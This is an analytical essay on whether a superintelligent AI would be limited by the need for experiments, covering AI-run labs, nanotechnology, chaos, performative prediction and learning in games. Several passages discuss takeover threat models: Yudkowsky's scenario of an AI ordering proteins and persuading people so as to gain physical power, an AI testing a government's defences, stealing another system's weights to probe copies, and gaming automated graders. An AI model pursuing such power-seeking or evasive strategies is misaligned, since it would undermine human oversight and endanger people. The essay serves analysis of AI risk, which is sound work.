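
Their claim that researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years is wrong. The laboratories did most of the sequencing between early 1999 and June 2000, when they announced a draft that covered about 90% of the genome. They spent much of the remaining time filling gaps and correcting errors. The 2003 version still lacked about 8%, mainly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not handle. Another group completed these in 2022 with machines that could read much longer pieces of DNA.

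The Human Genome Project finished in 13 years rather than the planned 15, a speedup of only about 1.15 times. The rate of sequencing rose far more than that because of better machines, more of them, and competition from the company Celera after 1998. The project is therefore a good example of faster apparatus. But the researchers knew from the start what they had to measure and had a method that worked, so they mostly needed to repeat it more cheaply. An AI trying to build something new might not know which measurements it needs.

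### Laboratories directed by AI

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a recent attempt to automate the whole cycle of experiment and revision. They connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks runs in Boston, to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with cellular machinery outside living cells. In each round, GPT-5 proposed mixtures, software rejected any that the robots could not make, and the robots prepared the rest and measured how much protein each mixture produced. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

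The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months, although OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000. The best mixture made a standard fluorescent protein at $422 per gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier work, and yielded 27% more. The earlier figures come from another laboratory's publication, so this was not a side-by-side comparison.

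It is also unclear how much of the gain is due to GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* points out that halfway through, the model gained access to the Internet and the earlier group's paper, and staff improved two of the main materials. Staff had already changed some stock solutions because identical mixtures gave results that varied by more than 40%. When the researchers tried twelve other proteins, only six appeared in detectable amounts. OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one system, and that the work still needed experienced people.

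Reasoning gave GPT-5 a good starting point, but it still needed thousands of tests. It designed the 7,502 mixtures of the first round using only what it had learned in training. It also suggested several useful ingredients before it saw the paper that had shown their importance. But the lowest cost kept falling as results came in, and the system beat the earlier record only in the later rounds.

The project also shows a weakness of parallel tests. To test so many mixtures, the robots used tiny wells, 384 to a plate, where yields are lower than in tubes, probably because the mixtures get less oxygen. Of the six best mixtures that Smith and colleagues list, the one with the highest yield in the wells ranked fifth in tubes. The measurements in the wells varied a lot, so the exact order is uncertain, but the quick test in wells was clearly an imperfect guide to the slower test in tubes.

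However, the project took six months, far longer than the reactions required. They were meant to run for 20 hours, so six rounds in a row need at least five days. Much of the extra time presumably went on preparing materials, running plates in batches and fixing problems, which more equipment and better organisation could shorten. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be right that laboratories of this kind could run much faster, even though no amount of thought would remove the 20-hour reaction time.

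On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had identified an unusual biological system in viruses that infect bacteria (NDTV, *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*). According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching an existing database of DNA sequences for enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500, which Anthropic says it narrowed to the 20 most compelling, and one agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for one enzyme. Anthropic said such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. It acknowledged that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme, and claimed only the pattern and its possible significance as new.

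Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says he and his colleagues had studied the system for four years and made the key finding more than a year before, but had not published it. They had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on what they shared. Anthropic replies that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and knew of no earlier publication. NDTV reports that there is no established evidence that the company used his work.

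If Mestre's results did reach the model, the agents discovered less by reasoning than Anthropic claims. Either way, the pattern was in the sequence databases, so a sufficiently careful search could have found it. The agents found a promising candidate in less than a day, but scientists still need laboratory experiments to establish what the system does, how it works and whether it can edit genes.

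### Nanotechnology without trial and error

People who disagree about step 2 have often argued about nanotechnology, because Yudkowsky uses it to show how an AI with only an Internet connection could gain physical power. In his scenario, the AI designs proteins, orders them from commercial laboratories and persuades someone to combine them. The proteins form a primitive machine that helps to build better machines, and eventually the AI no longer needs people to act for it.

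*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, a forum essay, argues that no AI could design a new kind of self-replicating nanobot that worked the first time. Engineers can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every part on it. Nobody has a similar catalogue of tested parts for nanomachines. An AI would have to build prototypes in first-class laboratories, see how they failed and try again. According to the essay, people could probably delay this process by years if they wanted to. The essay does not claim that nanobots are impossible, or that an AI would need them to cause a catastrophe.

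titotal explains why an AI would struggle to simulate everything, even though physicists already know the relevant laws. Schrödinger's equation governs the electrons in a material, but to solve it exactly for N electrons on a grid with K points in each dimension, a computer has to store about K^(3N) numbers. The smallest repeating unit of a salt crystal has 28 electrons, so even with only ten points in each dimension, the computer would have to store about 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

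Physicists therefore use approximations. In titotal's illustration, a fast method takes one minute for 100 electrons and a much more accurate one takes 100 minutes. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons for the fast method and with the fourth power for the accurate one, so at 10,000 electrons they take about two years and 19,000 years. Even the accurate method is off by about 8% on the band gap of diamond, a basic electrical property. titotal is over 99% confident that at least one step of Yudkowsky's plan is beyond practical computation, but doubts that a real AI would choose that plan.

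Yudkowsky answered *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* by pointing to protein folding. He wrote that in 2008 people told him even a superintelligence could not predict how a protein folds, and that the essay's style of reasoning would have led to the same conclusion. Then AlphaFold 2, a system far short of superintelligence, learned to predict the shapes of most proteins. He had claimed only that an AI could solve special cases, which it would choose because they were easy to predict.

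Other commenters objected that AlphaFold still makes errors, and that knowing a protein's shape is not the same as knowing what it does or how it interacts with other molecules. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, made considerable progress on interactions. A more lasting objection is that AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that researchers had worked out, mostly by experiment, over about fifty years. Its success is a good reason to distrust confident claims that a calculation is out of reach, but it also shows what an AI can do with a very large archive of experiments, and no such archive exists for machines that nobody has built.

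Yudkowsky's point about special cases is probably the better argument. Unlike a scientist, who has to explain whatever nature provides, an engineer can choose what to build. One commenter quoted Eric Drexler, who developed much of the theory of molecular nanotechnology, on how engineers make a water pipe reliable even though they can't predict the turbulence inside it. An AI could likewise choose parts whose behaviour it can calculate and add a margin for error. The essay's author replied that finding such designs, a reliable transistor for example, took a great deal of experimentation.

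The two sides therefore disagree about whether there is a set of parts that an AI could both predict from present knowledge and use to build something powerful. Nobody has shown whether there is. The commenter who quoted Drexler would not have bet at even odds either way, but leaned towards thinking that a superintelligence could succeed without prior experiments. They also suggested that a design could include its own experiments, for example by trying out variants without reporting each result to the AI. This would still be experimenting, though it would take less time.

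### What practice adds to knowledge

Ruthenis's *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* makes a more general case against relying on trial and error. In a simple model, a rule of thumb for acting well depends only on the structure of the environment and the goal, so anyone who knows both can work out the rule without practising. For example, someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre square is a good opening move without playing a game. Ruthenis argues that people rely on practice because it is usually the easiest way to learn how an environment works, and because slow, deliberate reasoning is hard for them.

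Several readers objected that this assumes the point in dispute, since an AI facing a new technology would not know E. One gave the example of a pinball machine with worn bumpers and small bumps in the table. No player, however intelligent, could master it from a photograph, because the photograph does not show the bumps. A good experimenter would not need thousands of games, but would have to roll the ball across the table from several directions or scan it with sensors. Ruthenis replied that using sensors supports the original point, since it replaces practice, and that the physical laws behind nanotechnology leave traces in far more existing data than the bumps on one table do.

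Ruthenis also argued that engineers could build a rocket that worked the first time without ever testing a full-size prototype. They could learn what they needed from small experiments, some of which would not involve rockets at all, although this would usually cost too much to be sensible. Ruthenis therefore concedes that some experiments would be needed, but establishes that practice is valuable only for the information it provides. An AI does not have to rehearse an action to perform it, and may be able to learn everything it needs from tests that look nothing like the final plan.

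Step 2 is therefore too strong if it means that an AI would need about as many experiments as human researchers do. It is more plausible if it means that an AI would need some experiments wherever its plan relied on a mechanism that nobody had measured. One comment on Ruthenis's essay describes the disagreement as whether 500 years of research would be compressed into five weeks or into 50 years, and adds that the final state is the same. The difference is crucial to the argument from experiment, because governments and rival developers could do a great deal in 50 years that they could not do in five weeks.

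## Why people, firms and other AIs are harder to learn about than physical systems

According to step 3 of the argument from experiment, many of the facts an AI would lack concern adaptive actors, which, unlike proteins, starlight or falling apples, react when somebody studies them. This difficulty is distinct from chaos, which may also make people hard to predict but affects storms and pinballs just as much.

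### Chaos

A system is chaotic if small errors about its present state grow exponentially. If the error starts at e₀ and grows at a rate λ, then after a time t it is

e(t) = e₀ × exp(λt)

A forecast is useful until the error reaches some limit E, so it lasts for

T = (1/λ) × ln(E / e₀)

An instrument that is k times more precise divides e₀ by k, which extends the forecast by ln(k)/λ, however precise the old instrument was. A thousandfold improvement adds 6.9/λ, and a second thousandfold improvement adds only another 6.9/λ. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call these "logarithmic returns" and conclude that even unlimited intelligence would be of little use for predicting some systems far ahead.

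AI Impacts, the research group that published their essay, gives the example of a pinball. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Here λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. Measurements a thousand times coarser would shorten the prediction by only about four bounces.

Weather may be even harder to predict than the formula suggests. Errors in forecasts of large low-pressure systems double about every three days, so measuring a thousand times more precisely, which offsets ten doublings, should add a month. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains that the gain is probably much smaller, because errors grow faster at smaller scales, such as those of clouds and the eddies inside them, and then spread to larger ones. In Palmer's illustration,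 a computer model forecasts accurately for 7 days. Halving its grid spacing adds 3.5 days, halving it again adds 1.75, and even an infinitely fine grid would reach only 14 days. Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion impose such a limit.

Palmer also describes a test of AI weather models, which now forecast about as well as physics-based models. Tobias Selz and George Craig reduced the starting error in both kinds of model by a factor of 1,000. In the physics-based models, the small errors grew very fast, as the theory predicts. The AI model did not reproduce this growth, which it could not have learned from its training data, so anyone who relied on it alone would overestimate how far ahead better measurements would let them forecast.

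Chaotic systems often have predictable averages. A forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next April may still know how often it rains in April. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably. They report that single neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically. Nobody knows how much this affects whole brains, but Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably inherently unpredictable. This would make it harder for a superintelligence to control a person precisely for long.

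A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that an intelligent agent would intervene rather than just forecast, and would need to predict less as it gained more control. AI Impacts accepts a version of this, saying that a controller might be able to control people it couldn't predict if it could make corrections faster than the errors grew. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* likewise argues that chaos would limit a superintelligence but not stop it from outsmarting humanity.

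These objections seem right about chaos. A good pinball player keeps the ball in play for a long time without predicting 12 bounces ahead. But a person, unlike a pinball, might notice that someone is steering them and look for a way to avoid it.

### When people respond to the prediction

The best-known account of this problem comes from economics. In the 1960s, many economists believed that a government could permanently raise output by accepting permanently higher inflation, because the two had risen together in past data. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), explained why the data could show this pattern even if the policy would not work.

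In Lucas's model, sellers see the price of their own goods immediately but have to guess what is happening to prices in general. When a seller's price rises, the cause could be higher demand for those particular goods or a rise in all prices, so the seller produces somewhat more. Across the economy, output exceeds its trend when inflation is higher than people expected:

output − trend = a × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

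Suppose a is 0.5 and people have long expected inflation of 2%. In years when inflation reaches 4%, output is 1% above trend. An economist who fits a line to these data would predict that permanent inflation of 4% will keep output 1% above trend. But once people expect 4%, the gain is 0.5 × (4 − 4) = 0. The data are accurate, and more data from the same period would lead to the same wrong prediction.

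It may still be possible to predict what the policy will do without trying it. Lucas predicted the failure by reasoning about what sellers know and want, and an AI could do the same if it understood people's motives well enough. However, Lucas thought this could work only for policies that people knew about and understood. If a government makes a series of unannounced decisions, people discover the pattern gradually and adjust in ways that no model could forecast. He concluded that policy makers who want to forecast citizens' responses must take them "into their confidence".

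An AI with a secret plan could not do that. But people may not adjust to something they have not noticed, and Lucas accepts that his critique usually does not invalidate short-term forecasts. A quick plan would usually suffer less from this problem than a slow one. Lucas gives a temporary tax surcharge as an exception, because people know the tax will end and so immediately change the share of their after-tax income that they spend.

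Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study the same problem in machine learning. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, a bank that thinks a customer is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. In their notation, θ is a predictive model, ℓ measures its error, and D(θ) is the distribution of data that results when people live with decisions based on θ. A model θ* is *performatively stable* if

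θ* = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ*)

A stable model is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining it on that data would not change it.

Suppose 5% of a bank's customers would default if the bank predicted no defaults, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds half a point of actual risk because the bank charges higher interest. If the bank predicts 5%, then 7.5% default. It retrains and predicts 7.5%, and then 8.75% default. With more retraining, the predictions approach 10%, where they match the actual default rate. Anyone who checked only their accuracy would find nothing wrong, even though the bank's interest rates caused half of the defaults.

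Retraining does not always converge on a stable model. Suppose drivers avoid whichever of two bridges an app predicts will be busy, so that a prediction of 80% for the north bridge sends 20% of drivers there, and a prediction of 20% sends 80%. An app that retrains on the latest figures will be wrong every day, although a prediction of 50% would come true. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining approaches a stable model if the error function is smooth and strongly curved, like a bowl, and people's behaviour is not too sensitive to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

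A stable model may also be far from the best one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives one case where a stable model can be worse than the best by any amount and another where methods for finding stable models lead to the worst model available. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that retraining can lead to different stable models depending on where it starts.

Each round of retraining on new data is in effect an experiment on the public, and it takes as long as people take to react. A good experimenter might still need very few rounds. In the bank example, two rounds are enough to find the straight line that links predictions to defaults, and from it the stable prediction of 10%. But this works only if people react to the same model in the same way each time. Perdomo and colleagues explicitly assume this, so their results do not cover people whose reactions change because they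 remember how the bank treated them.

### Tests that cannot be undone

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much memory can matter. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Suppose an agent plays 100 rounds against one of two types of opponent. An unconditional cooperator always cooperates. An unforgiving opponent cooperates until the agent defects, then defects in every remaining round. The agent's total points are as follows.

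| The agent's strategy | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unforgiving opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | 300 |
| Always defect | 500 | 5 + 99 × 1 = 104 |

As long as the agent cooperates, the two opponents behave identically, so it can watch for 99 rounds without learning which one it faces, and it has to defect to find out. If the opponent turns out to be unforgiving, the agent can no longer reach a total of 300 points, because it can earn at most 1 point a round from then on.

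If the opponent is an unconditional cooperator with probability p, an agent that tests in the first round expects 500p + 104(1 − p) points. This exceeds the 300 points from cooperating in every round only if p is above 196/396, or about 0.495. An agent can also count on 302 points by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, when the opponent can no longer retaliate. If it would otherwise do that, it should test in the first round only if p is above 0.5.

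Now suppose p is 0.4. An agent that always cooperates gets 300, and one that tests in the first round expects about 262. An agent that could read the opponent's type in a file first would defect against the cooperator and cooperate with the other type, for an expected total of 0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 300 = 380. Compared with always cooperating, reading the type raises the expected total by 80 points, while testing for it lowers the total by about 38. An experiment on a physical system usually leaves more chance to try again. If the café owner burns a tray of bread while testing her oven, she loses the bread, but the oven will bake the next tray just as well.

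How many points the agent loses by testing its opponent depends on how forgiving the opponent is. A *tit-for-tat* player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If the agent defects once and then cooperates, it gets 5 points, then 0, then 3 in each of the remaining 98 rounds. The total is 299, one point less than if it had always cooperated. Against an unconditional cooperator, the same test followed by 98 defections yields 498 points. If these were the only two possible types, the test would be worthwhile whenever the probability of an unconditional cooperator exceeded about half a percent.

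Real opponents vary in how they react to being tested. A shop that receives one odd order will probably keep selling to the customer, whereas a government that catches an AI testing its defences might shut the system down. Step 3 is therefore strongest where a single discovered test would cause a lasting change in the relationship.

Computer scientists have shown that no learning method can remove this difficulty in general. They usually judge a method by its *regret*, the number of points by which it falls short of the best fixed action. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), this measure ignores how an opponent would have reacted to different actions. Suppose the agent defects 100 times against the unforgiving opponent, which cooperates once and then defects 99 times. Constant defection is the best fixed action against those moves, so the ordinary regret is zero. But if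 the agent had always cooperated, the opponent would have too, and the agent would have scored 300 points rather than 104. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines *policy regret*, which takes such reactions into account and is 196 in this example.

They prove that if a learner sees only the results of its own actions and the opponent has unlimited memory, no method can guarantee that policy regret per round will shrink towards zero. For example, the unforgiving opponent could instead punish a first cooperation forever, and a learner that doesn't know which action triggers the punishment may choose it in round one. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the learner can succeed by repeating each action for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory, so that by the end of the block the opponent is reacting only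 to that action. This takes longer than learning about a system that does not react, and people and institutions can remember for decades.

These guarantees have to hold against the worst possible opponent. An agent with good prior knowledge of people could do much better on average, since few people would punish a stranger forever for cooperating.

### Learning to predict a rational opponent

Economists have asked whether players who reason well will learn to predict each other if they play the same game often enough. The standard positive result is from Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993. In their model, each player starts by assigning a probability to each strategy it thinks the others might use, updates these probabilities as it watches them play, and always chooses what is best given its beliefs. A player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give some probability to the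 strategies the others are actually using. If this holds for every player, the players learn to predict each other, and their play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

It is hard to find beliefs that include the opponent's actual strategy. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) starts by observing that no rule for predicting an opponent can succeed against every opponent. An opponent could play left whenever the rule gives "left" a probability of one half or less, and right whenever the rule gives it more than half. The rule's probability would then be wrong by at least one half every time.

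Nachbar shows that caution and good reasoning do not guarantee that players will learn to predict each other. Suppose each player expects the other to use one of a broad set of fairly simple strategies, and can learn to predict any strategy in the set. To take full advantage of these predictions, a player needs a strategy more complicated than any in the set. Since both players reason this way, each may end up using a strategy the other never considered. Nachbar proves that in many games no beliefs avoid this problem, as long as the set treats both players alike and includes trivial variations of each strategy. He does not claim that prediction is likely to fail.

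Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, extends the result to a larger class of games. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only need to be able to learn the strategies a rational opponent would use. This is possible in a class of games that includes coordination games, where players do best by matching each other's choices.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young prove a more striking result in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001). In their game, two players, A and B, each put down a coin every day. A wins a prize if the coins match, and B wins one if they differ. The prizes are snacks and drinks that vary with the outcome. Each player knows how much they like each prize, but not how much the other does. This resembles Friedrich Hayek's view that the knowledge used in a market is scattered among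 the people in it.

Suppose A correctly predicts that B will play tails. A will then play tails to match, but if B predicts equally well, B will foresee this and play heads, making A's prediction wrong. Both can be right only if they choose at random and each predicts the other's probabilities. A rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good. In Foster and Young's example, B has watched A for ten days and expects A to play heads with a probability of 0.127. For B to choose at random, B's liking for the four prizes would have to balance exactly at that probability. If tastes can take any value within a range, the chance of this is zero, so on any given day at least one player makes a bad prediction.

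This argument assumes that the players do not think about the future. Foster and Young extend the result to players who do. They consider games that differ slightly from a zero-sum game in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions. For almost all payoffs in these games, at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever learning method they use.

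The theorem guarantees only that at least one player fails to predict the other, and if a superintelligence plays against a person, that might well be the person. It also assumes that the players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's actions, whereas an AI might learn what its opponent wants by reading their emails. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may find the players' average behaviour quite regular even if neither player can predict the other's next move. An AI might therefore know fairly well how a thousand firms would respond to an offer without knowing how a particular rival would.

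The results are probably more relevant to AIs that face other AIs of similar ability. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a set of possible environments large enough to include the agents reasoning about it. It uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device, and that sometimes answers at random to avoid contradictions. Agents that explore in the right way approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, even if they start without knowing the game. One suitable method is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts for a time as if it were true. Agents that only do what seems best given their beliefs may continue to play badly, because they never try the action that would show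 those beliefs to be wrong.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein call their solution "purely theoretical", although computers could approximate it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends it to every computable game, with strategies that a computer can approximate more and more closely but can never confirm it has got right. *Fixed Points in Mortal Population Games* discusses another proposal, in which agents would reason with partial models of each other rather than complete ones.

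An agent that reaches an equilibrium may still not get what it wants. For example, constant defection by both players is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, as Leike notes in the thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Which equilibrium two agents reach depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* that a person can learn from a video without affecting anyone in it, but when several AI agents learn by interacting, each is both a source and a receiver of information, so an agent that tests another also teaches it something. They add that causes are much harder to identify when agents influence each other. The café owner, for example, might learn very little from comparing 24 cafés if AI agents ran them all and copied one another.

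### Winning without studying the opponent

All these results matter less if an agent does not need to predict its opponent. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any such game with a finite number of strategies, each player has a way of playing that guarantees at least a certain average result, whatever the other does. If the coin game is played for a dollar a round, a player who tosses the coin fairly will break even on average, even if the opponent knows this strategy in advance.

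A program can look for strong strategies of this kind by *self-play*, gradually improving as it plays against copies of itself. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way, starting from the rules alone, and beat the leading programs of the time. It did not need to study how its opponents played.

*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a person can't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same of an AI that steers events in the real world. If they are right, such an AI likewise would not need to predict every human move, and it might look for plans that work without detailed predictions of anyone.

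Self-play only approximates an unbeatable strategy. In 2022 researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The attacker eventually won more than 97% of its games against a very strong version of KataGo, although amateurs could beat the attacker. KataGo had apparently never encountered this kind of play while training against itself. An opponent with enough time may therefore find a weakness in even a very strong player.

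Most plans for gaining power involve several actors, some of whom have to help. In Yudkowsky's story of the alien message, for example, somebody has to be persuaded to mix the vials. Such plans differ from a struggle between one AI and a united humanity, which might resemble a two-player zero-sum game. Where cooperation matters, there may be several incompatible equilibria. Two programs that learn to drive by self-play might both learn to keep left, which works between them but would cause crashes in France, where people drive on the right. The programs could not have worked out the French convention from the rules of the game they trained on.

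In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War and move at the same time. A player can rarely win without allies, but no agreement is binding. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook AI Research trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play, in a form of the game without negotiation. DORA played better than human experts in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, one DORA did poorly against six agents that had learned from human games, and one of those agents did even worse against six copies of DORA, apparently because the two kinds of agent had settled on incompatible ways to play. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play alone might not be enough to reach superhuman level in the seven-player game.

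Later agents combined self-play with records of how people play. A planning method behind them chooses an action a with probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / c)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a human would choose a, Q(a) is the value the agent expects from a, and c sets how closely the agent keeps to human habits. Suppose people choose X 90% of the time and Y 10%, but the agent expects Y to be worth one point more than X. The agent then chooses Y about 23% of the time if c is 1, and about 86% of the time if c is 0.25. With a moderate value of c, an agent can improve on human play while remaining understandable to human partners.

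This worked well. In 2022 an agent called Diplodocus, from the same group of researchers, came first against 62 human players in a 200-game tournament without negotiation. Later that year Meta announced Cicero, which also negotiated in English and had learned from about 40,000 human games that included messages. Over 40 games in an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who took part in more than one game. In a 2024 study, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues organised further games and found that Cicero won mainly through good tactics and was less able than people to persuade or deceive.

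Language models have since reduced the specialised training needed to play Diplomacy. In 2025, Kaixuan Xu and colleagues introduced DipLLM, a fine-tuned language model that beat Cicero in the version without negotiation, using 1.5% as much training data. Alexander Duffy and colleagues showed in the same year that ordinary language models could play the full game, including negotiation, without any special training. This fits Ferrarotti and colleagues' general point that language models start with a great deal of knowledge about social behaviour, unlike older agents that had to learn everything by interacting.

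The history of Diplomacy therefore only partly supports step 3. Reasoning from the rules was not enough to cooperate with people, but most of the missing facts were in existing data. An AI could probably learn the general habits of human negotiators by reading. It would still have to find out how particular people and governments would treat a powerful AI once they knew what it was, and recorded games between humans contain little evidence about that.

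Other AIs could be harder or easier to learn about than people. There is no long record of how new models deal with one another, and each new version may behave differently from the last. But an AI that had obtained another system's weights could run a copy and test it repeatedly, restoring it to its earlier state each time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it could defect against the copy to find out whether the original was unforgiving, then cooperate with the original from the first round. This method would be less reliable if the copy could tell it was being tested, or if the original had learned something new since being copied.

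## Whether the missing data come only from use in the economy

An AI may lack many facts about adaptive actors. Reed thinks that for most skills it can get them only through deployment, so an AI that never left its developer's data centre could not become good at those skills. He is arguing against a common expectation that once AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves, they will soon be superhuman at everything else. Reed warns that some of his claims are bombastic, but his argument has clear premises, some much stronger than others.

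### Practice, data and simulation

Reed's first premise is that AI systems become good at what they practise. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and its developers reward success. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for such training. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week building an environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. Reed thinks this explains why AI systems' abilities are so uneven. A model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses, and he sees no reason for this unevenness to change once AI does the research.

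His second premise is that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things. The Internet contains much writing about most jobs but few records of people doing them. Programming is the main exception, since programs are text. Reed compares the usual training to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary rather than chess games. A model trained on plenty of strategy advice for the board game Dominion learns to write advice that looks good, but does not necessarily learn to win.

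The usual reply is that future systems will have better *sample efficiency*, meaning they will learn more from each example. Reed answers that this cannot help where there are no examples. A system that learns an amount e from each of n examples learns e × n in total, which is zero if n is zero, however large e is.

But n is rarely zero. Reed sometimes says that AI companies do not have the data and sometimes that nobody has them. A bank's records of its loan negotiations are existing data, even though an AI company would have to buy them or an AI would have to steal them. Reed accepts this when he says that organisations holding such records have far more power than they realise. Examples from related tasks also help, because some of what a system learns from how people bargain over houses applies to how they bargain over ships.

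Reed gives two reasons why simulation cannot fill the gap. The first is that an isolated AI could not tell whether it was improving. Reed reports that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. An AI trained to satisfy such graders would run into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It would seem to approach superintelligence while only getting better at tests, an outcome Reed calls a "Goodhart Singularity". He expects the problem to be much worse for skills such as winning an election, where the only reliable test is a real election.

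His other reason is that some of the data are created only when people interact. He therefore concludes that AI will have to be deployed before it can become superhuman in most fields. The one alternative he allows is for AI companies to recreate parts of the economy themselves, for example by building factories and paying workers to wear cameras. This too would take time and a lot of money.

### What Reed takes from Hayek

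Reed calls the point about dealings Hayekian, though he admits he may not fully understand it, and a footnote credits an earlier economist, Ludwig von Mises. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek asked how an economy can make good use of knowledge that no single person has. Suppose tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for it. The price rises, and thousands of firms use less tin without knowing why it became scarcer. To get the same result by command, a planning office would need to know what each firm knows about its stocks, machines and customers. Much of this knowledge is local and soon out of date.

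In this example the knowledge already exists. The mine's owner knows that the mine has closed, and each firm knows how much tin it could do without. The planner has to collect this knowledge in time. An AI would have the same problem, but it could read much faster than a planning office in 1945, and people now leave digital records of much of what they once kept in their heads.

Reed's argument needs the stronger claim that nobody is withholding the data, because they "don't exist anywhere yet". Hayek came closer to this in a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, where he argued that competition is useful because it reveals facts that nobody would otherwise know. Suppose the café owner wonders what her regulars would pay for coffee with cardamom. They don't know either, because none of them has tasted it. An AI could estimate the price from sales of other spiced drinks, and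 the estimate might be good enough. It would be less reliable if the price also depended on whether the rival café copied the drink.

Reed's example is the board game Twilight Imperium, which takes about twelve hours to play. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and within five minutes of the start his plan has almost no predictive value. This shows how hard it is to plan against adaptive actors, as the theorems on learning in games also suggest. It is weaker evidence against simulation, because Reed plays rarely and prepares alone, whereas a program could first play a million games against copies of itself. A program trained this way might, however, share the weakness of the Diplomacy agent that could not cooperate with players trained on human games.

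### Three related views

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, agree with Reed that human data will not be enough. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped found the study of reinforcement learning. They argue that an agent without feedback from the world would become an "echo chamber" of what people already believe, and that it must test its assumptions by acting. They concede that earlier agents mastered games in simulators but not open-ended problems in the real world.

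Silver and Sutton differ from Reed over where the feedback can come from. They think a robotic arm, a telescope or a program that checks proofs can supply experience just as a customer can. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. They also think an agent connected to the world would find plenty of measures of success, such as sales, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. On their view, deployment is one source of experience among several, and an AI could make a lot of progress in fields where instruments or software can check the results.

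The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel introduced the phrase "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" in a June 2025 essay on his podcast's website. He imagines many copies of an AI doing different jobs throughout the economy, learning as they work, and combining what they learn. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expects this to be the main source of improvement once AI reaches roughly human level.

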